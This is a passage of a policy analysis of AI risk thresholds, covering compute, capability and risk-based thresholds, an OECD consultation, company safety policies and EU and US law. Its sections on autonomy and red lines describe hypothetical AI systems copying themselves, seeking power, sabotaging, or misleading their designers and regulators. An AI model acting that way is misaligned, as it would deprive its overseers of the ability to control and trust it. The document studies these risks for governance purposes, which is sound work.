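In the essay, first posted on 8 July 2024, Hooker also responds to the idea of using a threshold as a first filter. She warns of false negatives, risky models that fall below the threshold and so escape an audit. Even a good second stage could not catch these models, because they would never reach it. Numbers are also hard to change once they are in law, and Hooker thinks the American figure probably influenced the European debate.

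Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of compute thresholds from autumn 2024, argues that without some filter, governments would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. The article accepts that a threshold might miss a few dangerous models, but argues that catching them would take thousands of tests on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

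Transformer also limits the claim to what it calls "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but one may soon acquire, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. If these abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, a filter can give early warning even if smaller models catch up later. It does little about that later spread, which the article explicitly sets aside. Much of Hooker's evidence is about small models catching up with large ones. The harder disagreement is over whether the largest training runs will keep producing dangerous abilities first, and the answer has become less certain since the consultation.

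### What happened to the proxy

OpenAI released an early version of o1, a "reasoning model", on 12 September 2024, while the consultation was still open. Such models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters would use about 1.4 × 10^13 operations to write a 100-token answer, and a hundred times as many to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. This extra compute can improve the answer considerably without adding to the compute used in training.

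Transformer had already recognised the difficulty that o1 posed, and suggested that regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or for running the model. Counting reinforcement learning is fairly simple, since a developer can add that compute to the training total. Counting the compute used to run a model is harder because it depends on what customers ask and how long they let the model work, so the developer can't know it before release.

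*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three weaknesses in training-compute thresholds: the compute a model uses when it runs; distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one; and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. The passage shows that these objections were still current in 2026, but it adds little independent evidence for them because it relies partly on Hooker's essay.

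DeepSeek's models are a better test. The company built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on DeepSeek-V3, and reported that R1 scored 71.5% on the hardest version of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Meta reported a GPQA score of 51.1% for Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than eleven times as much pre-training compute as DeepSeek-V3. The test set-ups may have differed, but the gap is large. DeepSeek-V3 had already scored 59.1% without R1's reasoning training, so more efficient pre-training explains part of the gain and the reasoning training explains the rest.

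This result favours Hooker. Heim and Koessler had referred to "orders of magnitude", and the gap here was only about one. But the European and American thresholds are also one order of magnitude apart, so the difference matters to a regulator. When compute is calculated from active parameters, as is usual, one of the strongest open models of early 2025 was below both thresholds.

DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence against the idea that compute thresholds can give early warning. OpenAI's o1 had shown this kind of reasoning about four months before R1 was released. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, but it may well have been above the European threshold, since outside estimates put the earlier GPT-4 above it. If so, the threshold would have caught the ability when it first appeared, giving regulators about four months before R1, an openly available model below the threshold, came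 close to matching it.

Distillation lets smaller models catch up with less compute. Meta used its largest Llama model to improve the smaller ones, so models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP gained some of the benefit of a training run above it. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a developer could exploit this by training a large "teacher" and then a nearly as capable "student" that stays below the threshold. It adds that the tactic may fail in the EU, where the law allows other evidence of high capability, such as benchmarks.

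The number of models above each threshold has also changed. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26. They found one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, that was officially reported above 10^25. Outside estimates put a few others above 10^25, and there were perhaps a handful more. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25, and it estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, was above 10^26.

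Such growth was predictable, since Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used in leading training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it rises tenfold in roughly 20 months, so a fixed threshold set at the level of the largest training runs is well below that level within two years. Hooker complained in 2024 that the thresholds applied to almost no existing models, but a year later the more common complaint about the European threshold was that it covered too many. The 14 respondents who expected compute thresholds to become outdated quickly were right about the numbers, though a government can revise a number and still use compute as the measure.

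### The compute lines in law since 2024

The US federal threshold was the first to be removed. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it partly covers reasoning models, but it excludes the compute they use when they run. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

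New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, which uses the same threshold of 10^26. To address the teacher-and-student problem, the version that the state legislature had passed in June also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Both states combined compute with a second criterion, much as the 26 respondents had wanted. But revenue and cost are better indicators of whether a company can afford to comply with regulation than of how dangerous its models are. A small company with a very capable model would avoid California's strictest requirements.

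The EU kept using compute thresholds and added detail in guidelines for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published on 18 July 2025 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, and so subject to basic duties such as documentation, if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate certain kinds of output, such as text or images. The draft had proposed 10^22. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute it took to train. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might be.

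The presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP stayed in place. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can contest it with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Together, these rules can in principle correct errors in both directions, as Heim and Koessler recommended, but the Commission has to notice a dangerous model below the threshold before it can designate it.

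Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the guidelines also set a rough test for companies that modify someone else's model: they take on a provider's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Since fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the original compute, very few companies will reach the limit. The test therefore spares small firms the heavy burden that concerned Heim and Koessler, but it also leaves out most of the improvements that use little compute, which worried Hooker.

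*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft guidelines in the German parliament's lobby register, follows the same pattern as the consultation. It describes capability tests as the best measure and compute as the most suitable numerical proxy for now. It proposes adding an optional capability-based route and raising the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

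The submission also objects to adding the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original. A company might then avoid a minor safety fix because the extra training would push the model over the threshold. Companies subject to the rules have an obvious interest in a higher threshold, but the example is fair, because the threshold would then discourage the kind of work it is supposed to encourage.

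The EU's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes delays to the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but mentions no change to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can change that threshold through a delegated act, which does not require lawmakers to reopen the whole Act.

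## What did respondents want measured besides compute?

When the OECD asked which thresholds would be valuable apart from those tied to compute, respondents most often named capability thresholds. Only 19 of the 45 did so, however, and the other answers ranged from the number of people who use a system to the quality of its training data. Schuett and colleagues counted them as follows:

| What the threshold would measure | Participants |
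|---|---|
| Model capabilities, paired with adequate mitigations | 19 |
| Deployment context and user reach | 14 |
| Probability and severity of harm | 13 |
| Autonomy | 11 |
| Data quality | 6 |
| Economic impact | 5 |
| Self-replication, as a red line | 3 |
| Transparency | 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2 |
| Regulatory compliance | 1 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 1 |

The rows overlap, so their sum means little. Autonomy and self-replication are both capabilities, so a respondent who worried about models copying themselves could appear under capability, autonomy, red lines or all three.

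Data quality and algorithmic efficiency are odd candidates for a threshold. One respondent pointed out that removing duplicates from the training data can improve a model without extra computing. That is a good reason to distrust a count of operations, but a regulator still wouldn't know at what point better data becomes dangerous. Both factors affect what the finished model can do, so a test of its capabilities would capture their effects.

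Transparency and regulatory compliance describe the developer's conduct. A threshold for either would presumably be a minimum, with scrutiny starting when a developer discloses or complies too little. The respondent who raised interactions between AI agents argued that their joint behaviour is hard to predict from training each one in isolation, which is a problem for any threshold that relies on testing one model at a time.

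### From a threat to a safeguard

One of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers known chemical and biological weapons, illustrates the steps from a possible harm to a safeguard against it:

1. **Threat model.** The developer describes who might cause harm and what currently stops them. Here, a person or small group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, wants a weapon that could do catastrophic damage but lacks the skill to make and use it.
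2. **Dangerous capability.** The developer works out what a model would have to do to remove that obstacle. In this case, it would have to give such people significant help in obtaining and deploying the weapon.
3. **Evaluation.** Testers find out whether the model can do it. They may use sets of questions, red-teaming or "human uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model.
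4. **Mitigation.** If the model has the capability, the safeguards must match it. Anthropic's include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model's weights.

Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may improve its defences, either of which makes harm less likely.

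According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), many company frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI systems, so each model can look acceptable beside the last one while the total risk keeps rising. Companies also often fail to specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, according to the paper. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons avoids both problems by assuming a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and comparing the team's prospects with what they would be if it had only the best AI models of 2023.

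### When has a model crossed the threshold?

Koessler and colleagues preferred capability thresholds for everyday decisions partly because testing a model is much easier than estimating risk. Testing is still not easy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated attack on a company network as its main measure of hacking ability. The attack takes 32 steps, and no model released before 2026 completed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six.

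Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. At the 95% confidence level, two successes are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, and six successes with a rate of 26% to 88%. Even ten failures do not rule out a true rate of 30%.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards once the lower end of this range is above zero. They chose the rule so that one lucky attempt would not decide the result, but under their method the lower end rises above zero as soon as the model succeeds once. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of crossing this threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. They are right to insist on fixing the number of attempts in advance, since a developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could run fewer.

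Test results also depend on how much computing the model may use while it works. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at one limit might succeed at a higher one, and a determined attacker could pay for the extra computing.

Some capabilities have no such test. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". Capability thresholds are easiest to apply when models are far below them. When a model is close to a threshold and the answer matters most, its developer may have to rely on the kind of expert judgement that makes risk estimates unreliable.

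### Autonomy and red lines

The 11 respondents who mentioned autonomy recommended looking for dangerous things a model could do on its own, such as copying itself or manipulating people as well as an expert. Most threat models for weapons start with a human who wants to cause harm. A highly autonomous system might cause harm without one, so keeping bad actors away from it would not be enough.

Three respondents treated self-replication as a red line. A red line works like a capability threshold until the test result comes in, but if the model has the capability, no safeguard makes that capability acceptable. This avoids arguments about whether safeguards are good enough, and it also means giving up any good the capability could do.

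Agreeing on a list is easier than stating red lines that depend only on capabilities. Schuett and colleagues reproduce five that Western and Chinese scientists proposed at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024. No AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and helped;
- take actions to increase its power unduly;
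- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would cross the other lines.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and misleading people are about a system's capabilities. A developer might discover a breach of the line on power only after it happened, because that line is about what the system does. The weapons line depends partly on safeguards, because a model that reliably refuses to help with a weapon may not add to anyone's ability to build one.

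A strict red line on cyberattacks would have prevented organisations from using Claude Mythos Preview to defend themselves. The model carried out whole simulated attacks by itself, which brings it close to the line, although success in a simulation doesn't prove that it could do the same to a well-defended company. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations, which could use its hacking ability to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

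### What "one in a billion" means

Thirteen respondents wanted thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm. The usual model for such thresholds is the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, or a chance of one in 100 million on a ten-hour flight.

The aviation figure is usable because it covers a specific kind of failure over a specific amount of flying, and because engineers have long records of how often parts break. Anyone setting a similar limit for AI would first have to define its scope. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months as a convenient period because it matches the business year, but note that a biological weapon might take several years to develop and so fall outside it.

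The range of harms a limit covers also matters. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the new limit is more than three times each of the old ones.

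Many regulators set two limits on risk. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these limits, a common rule is to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they address the harm itself. A limit in deaths or dollars lets a company treat biological and cyber risks consistently, whereas separate capability thresholds for each may allow very different levels of danger. If the company sets the limit before it sees the risk estimate, it will find it harder to decide afterwards that the estimated risk is acceptable. It can also choose how to reduce the risk, so a regulator does not lock in safeguards that soon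 become outdated.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that reliable estimates of AI risk do not exist. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to develop or release.

### From risk to capability: an invented example

This example of the conversion uses invented numbers. A regulator decides that a new model may add at most $100 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks. Analysts estimate that criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year and that each successful attack does $20 million of damage. They also have a hacking test scored from 0 to 1, and they estimate that a model with a perfect score would raise each attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, with proportionally smaller increases for lower scores.

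Added damage = attempts × damage per success × added chance of success

Added damage = 1,000 × $20 million × (0.01 × score) = $200 million × score

The added damage reaches $100 million at a score of 0.5, so the regulator can convert its threshold for harm into a threshold for the test score. It can tell developers that any model scoring above 0.5 needs safeguards that bring the added damage back below the limit.

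Suppose each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all three are too low by that much, the added damage is 27 times larger and the threshold should be a score of about 0.02, which even a weak model might reach. If all three are too high by that much, a perfect score would add only about $7 million of damage, and no model would need safeguards.

Independent errors would partly cancel out. But if each estimate has a 90% range of a factor of three, with errors equally likely in either direction on a multiplicative scale, the 90% range for the threshold still runs from about 0.07 to more than three times the highest possible score, so moderate uncertainty about three inputs leaves the regulator with almost no idea where to set the threshold.

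Anterola and colleagues attempted a real calculation of this kind in 2026, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate, so the choice of starting point alone can greatly change the answer.

They concluded that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion a year in expected damage, even with the lowest starting figure. To keep that damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to restrict access until the model did about 1.5% of the harm it would do if publicly available. The limit would be about 7.5% with the lowest starting figure and 0.75% with the highest.

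Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, including how much AI would increase the number of attacks and their chance of success. They chose $1 billion because it appears in California's SB 53, but the law applies it to a single incident, not a yearly total. They found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons.

A rough estimate can still be useful if every plausible input leads to the same decision. On their assumptions, this held for releasing such a model to the public, but the decision on restricted access depended on which numbers they chose.

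### "No one knows or can agree"

One respondent objected to risk thresholds, arguing that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

Koessler and colleagues largely concede the point about evidence. There have been few past incidents, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. They propose collecting data on near misses and small-scale harms. Until estimates improve, they would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. For example, if an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company could have to notify its board or run more tests, instead of having the release automatically blocked.

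Regulators in other industries also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but they set limits anyway. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that different authorities set for accidents killing 1,000 people. The accepted likelihood ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Companies that release AI models already accept some level of risk on society's behalf, usually without stating it. A published threshold would at least give people a specific limit to debate, though it would not make the risk estimates compared with it any more accurate.

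Respondents also feared that companies would underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, splitting a risk into stages and giving each stage to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining the material, and others how much it helps with producing, formulating and releasing it. No single assessor could then control the final estimate, but small biases would still compound. If the final estimate multiplied the five results together and each assessor lowered theirs by 20%, it would fall by about two-thirds.

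A broader objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that nobody could hold the supplier responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues answer that a threshold need not cover every consequence. They would focus on single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company further down the chain could be held accountable. Such a threshold would cover harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack but could exclude job losses from automation.

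A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, but since the consultation, companies and lawmakers have been readier to define severe harm than to say what probability of it is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition. SB 53 sets the cutoff at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and gives no probability.

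Anthropic now publishes assessments of likelihood, mostly in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses "very unlikely" and "low" in its main conclusions about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Words avoid false precision, but two readers can attach very different numbers to "very unlikely", so the respondent's complaint still applies.

### Where a model is used, and by whom

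The 14 respondents who wanted thresholds for deployment context and user reach were worried about harm that depends on where and how widely a model is used. Capability thresholds mainly address the worst that a very powerful model could do, but a much weaker model can also do harm if a hospital uses it to decide which patients to see first, or if it makes small mistakes while serving a great many people. For example, a system that makes a harmful error in one case out of 1,000 would harm ten people in a pilot with 10,000 cases and 100,000 people over 100 million cases, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

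To set a threshold based on how AI systems are used, a regulator first sorts them by use, then decides which uses are sensitive and how many users or decisions should trigger extra duties. One respondent suggested grouping systems by intended use so that each field could have its own rules. Much of this information is easy to obtain, because a company usually knows how many customers it has and a hospital knows what it bought a system for.

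Context thresholds can come too late, because a model's reach becomes clear only after release and new uses may appear long after the developer has finished testing. A company's most powerful model may have no outside users, yet a thief could steal it or the company could misuse it internally. Nobody can reliably count the users of a model whose weights anyone may download. Context thresholds can catch cases that capability thresholds would miss, such as the badly chosen hospital system, but they can't replace capability thresholds.

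Anterola and colleagues combine the two by treating access as part of the risk. They multiply the expected harm from a model by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public service. The factor is lower if the developer vets its customers, and can exceed 1 if the weights are public, because users can then remove the safeguards. A model may therefore be acceptable for use inside a company but not as a free download.

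*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that most company frameworks set out what developers must do as capabilities grow but contain little about who may obtain those capabilities. Anthropic's policy partly fills this gap. It describes its triggers as capability or usage thresholds. One applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. A company could cross that threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility.

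Anthropic also made a decision about access when it restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and it did so without a cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy had listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, two months before the restriction, dropped the category. The restriction was cautious, but nobody could have predicted it from the policy or used the policy to hold Anthropic to it.

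Hacking also involves more than one skill. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis in which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but less clearly ahead at finding them. They would track the two skills separately because a model could cross a threshold for one and not the other.

### What companies and the EU have adopted

Respondents named capability thresholds most often, and industry has mostly settled on them too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, calls them an effective compromise because capabilities are more closely related to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The brief would use compute only as a first filter. It acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release.

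The Forum also describes a newer type, the outcome-based threshold, which Meta had introduced that month. The developer starts with an outcome it considers intolerable, lists the scenarios that could lead to it, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of them. Because the test covers only scenarios the model would uniquely enable, a new model might pass the test however dangerous it is if a rival's model or a free download already offers the same help.

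Companies that use capability thresholds still put them in very different places. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three developers in July 2026:

| Company and version | What crosses the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
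| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold |

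OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold and remain below Google DeepMind's. This makes Google DeepMind's close to a risk threshold, but without a number. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current, and that version has no cyber threshold either.

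When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it also changed what it promises under its capability thresholds. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy still lists the mitigations Anthropic considers adequate for each capability, but Anthropic guarantees only its own plan, which may fall short of them.

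Anthropic reasons that a careful company that stopped alone could leave AI development to careless ones. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that if each company measures its risk against what it expects competitors to release, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to. To provide some protection against this, Anthropic must now report the absolute level of risk as well as its own contribution, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the comparison with competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judges that, on balance, being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. That is fair, but it also means the earlier threshold was weaker than it looked.

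The EU prescribes a format for risk thresholds but lets companies set their own, so two companies can both comply with different thresholds. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, define "systemic risk tiers" for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and may also include a model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended, with capabilities as the main trigger and risk estimates in support.

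Only five respondents proposed thresholds for economic impact, based on the value that AI adds by automating research and development, but the idea has since become more important. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research that is also based on more than test scores. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

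Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares a year's growth. In Anthropic's example, computing and efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together make ninefold growth. Two such years give 81-fold growth (9 × 9), and doubling the speed means achieving that in one year. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Otherwise the threshold would give no warning until progress had already accelerated.

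In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes putting a limit of this kind into law. He calls for "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. On 30 November, the day the essay appeared, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had clarified in April that it could pause development even where its policy did not require a pause, so this one does not by itself show that a model had crossed a threshold.

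## Who should set thresholds, and what should follow when one is crossed?

AI companies mostly write their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them, but many respondents wanted other people involved. In its fourth question, the OECD asked how to set thresholds and measure systems against them. Schuett and colleagues counted five main suggestions in the responses: expert assessment (12 participants), scenario planning (10), public consultation (8), existing standards and frameworks (8), and adaptive testing and monitoring (4). A government could use all five, since some concern who decides and others how to work out a threshold or check a model against it.

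For an expert assessment, a regulator would ask specialists to estimate how likely a given capability is to lead to serious harm and to explain their reasoning so that others could challenge it. Their estimate would not be binding until a regulator or a company adopted it.

Scenario planning starts from a possible disaster. For example, a team might write out how attackers could black out a city by attacking the electricity grid, and mark the steps where a model's help would make the difference. The threshold would then cover the ability to help with those steps. Governments would have to take part, because they know more than AI companies about the grid's weak points. The method doesn't cover disasters that nobody on the team imagines.

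Respondents who favoured existing standards pointed to NIST's risk management framework, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and the American law on health records (HIPAA). The two laws already bind many organisations that handle personal data or patient records. NIST's framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. None of the three specifies when a model becomes too dangerous, so they would help more with procedure than with setting thresholds.

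Adaptive testing would require developers to keep changing their tests as models improve, because people learn little from a test that every new model passes. Only four respondents raised it, although a regulator can't enforce a capability threshold without good tests. Two respondents wanted companies to be formally responsible for assessments. One asked for global harmonisation and another for more investment in research.

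### Who gets a say

One reason given for involving many groups was the fear of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI is probably more exposed to this than most industries because many of the people who best understand the largest models work for the companies that build them, and those companies also hold the test results. A panel chosen only for its expertise might therefore hear mostly the industry's view. Capture could also lead to strict thresholds, since an established developer might welcome one if it could afford to comply and its smaller rivals could not.

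Schuett and colleagues cite a large literature supporting broad participation, especially by the people most at risk, who often belong to historically marginalised communities. Some participants in the OECD's study objected that the public, including those most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

The objection is stronger for technical questions than for value judgements. Few people outside the field could judge whether a simulated attack on a company network is a good test of hacking ability. But expertise in machine learning is little help in deciding whether faster medical research is worth a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths. This suggests that the public should help decide how much risk to accept, and specialists should work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level.

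But the specialists would still have most of the power. In the invented cyberattack example above, errors in three estimates moved the capability threshold across the whole scale, even though the acceptable level of damage stayed the same. The people who make those estimates may influence the threshold more than the people who choose the acceptable damage. A public panel would need to see the estimates and hear from experts who disagree with them.

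Anyone could respond to the OECD's call for comments, but many of those who did were specialists. A government that wanted to hear from the wider public would have to recruit people, for instance by choosing a panel by lot and paying its members for their time.

### After a threshold is crossed

The fifth question was what requirements should apply to a system that exceeds a threshold. The counts below are from Schuett and colleagues, who explain the measures only briefly, so the other columns describe what each measure would probably involve.

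| Requirement | Participants | In practice | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring with testing | 15 | Watch how the model behaves in use and repeat the tests when the model or its tools change | The developer, and businesses that build products on the model |
| Accountability and liability | 13 | Notify named bodies that the model has crossed the threshold, and pay for any harm | The developer, with regulators and courts to enforce it |
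| Detailed mitigation measures | 10 | Set out the safeguards and show that they work | The developer |
| Third-party evaluation through licensing or certification | 5 | Obtain an outsider's approval | The developer, the evaluator, and whoever accredits evaluators or grants licences |

Monitoring works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers, where it can see misuse and withdraw access. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't do either for copies that other people run.

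Liability influences developers mainly because they expect to have to pay for harm. It is weaker against the largest harms, because a disaster could cost more than the developer owns, and a victim may struggle to prove that the model caused the harm. A threshold could help with proof. For example, a law might require the developer of a model above the threshold to show that the model did not contribute to the harm.

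One respondent wanted a developer to notify its own board, the government and a separate public authority, such as the EU AI Office or the US Federal Trade Commission. The expert survey, which overlapped with the consultation, contained statements that listed the same three recipients and the same two examples. The respondent may have seen the survey or drawn on the same source. Another respondent wanted companies to publish their safety plans and development roadmaps so that outsiders could examine them.

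Licensing is the only measure in the table that would let someone outside the company refuse permission, and the fewest respondents mentioned it. Schuett and colleagues report no count for pausing development or withdrawing a model, although 16 companies had promised at the Seoul summit to stop if they could not keep risk below their thresholds. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since people asked about "requirements" are likely to list conditions for continuing.

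The question also covered "any given threshold", which makes the counts harder to use. A respondent might want a short report from every developer above a compute threshold and a full licence for any model that could help make a biological weapon. The published totals do not separate answers by type of threshold.

### How other industries divide the work

Eva Behrens, one of the respondents, and Bengüsü Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation for CFG. They found much the same arrangement in all four. A state agency decides how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, the company has to prove that its product or plant is safe enough, and inspectors keep checking. Companies of the same type in the same country follow the same rules. The table gives their American examples.

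| Industry | What the state sets | How the company proves safety | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Limits on the yearly chance of core damage and of a large radioactive release | A safety analysis, which the operator has to keep up to date | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Food | Maximum pesticide residues and daily intakes of chemicals | A plan identifying the points in production where the maker must control a hazard | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state inspectors and often private auditors |
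| Medicines | Limits on adverse events, and manufacturing standards | Laboratory studies and clinical trials | The FDA, before and after the medicine goes on sale |
| Aviation | A limit of one critical system failure per billion flight-hours | Safety cases, technical assessments and scientific studies | The Federal Aviation Administration |

The nuclear limits are the clearest example of a working risk threshold. An American operator has to show that the chance of core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel, is below 10^-4 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below 10^-6. If 100 reactors were exactly at these limits, there would be core damage at one of them about once a century and a large release about once in 10,000 years. The containment around each reactor would therefore have to prevent a large release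 in 99 of every 100 core-damage accidents.

Britain relies less on numbers. The operator submits a safety case that lists the hazards and shows that it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", the formal name for the cost rule above. The Office for Nuclear Regulation judges each plant separately, so two plants can satisfy it with different safeguards. If it decides a plant is too dangerous, it can withhold or revoke the licence, and the operator has to stop until it has made improvements and the regulator has accepted a new safety case. Australia's aviation regulator also gives operators more room to make an individual case, which Behrens and Özcan say makes it easier to accommodate new technology such as drones.

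Regulators still have to choose an acceptable level of risk. The NRC decided that a nuclear plant should pose no more risk to its neighbours than other ways of generating energy. British officials compared nuclear risk with the risks people accept in everyday life, such as traffic accidents. Both are political choices expressed as technical standards. Behrens and Özcan want governments to make the same kind of choice for AI in consultation with groups that represent the people affected.

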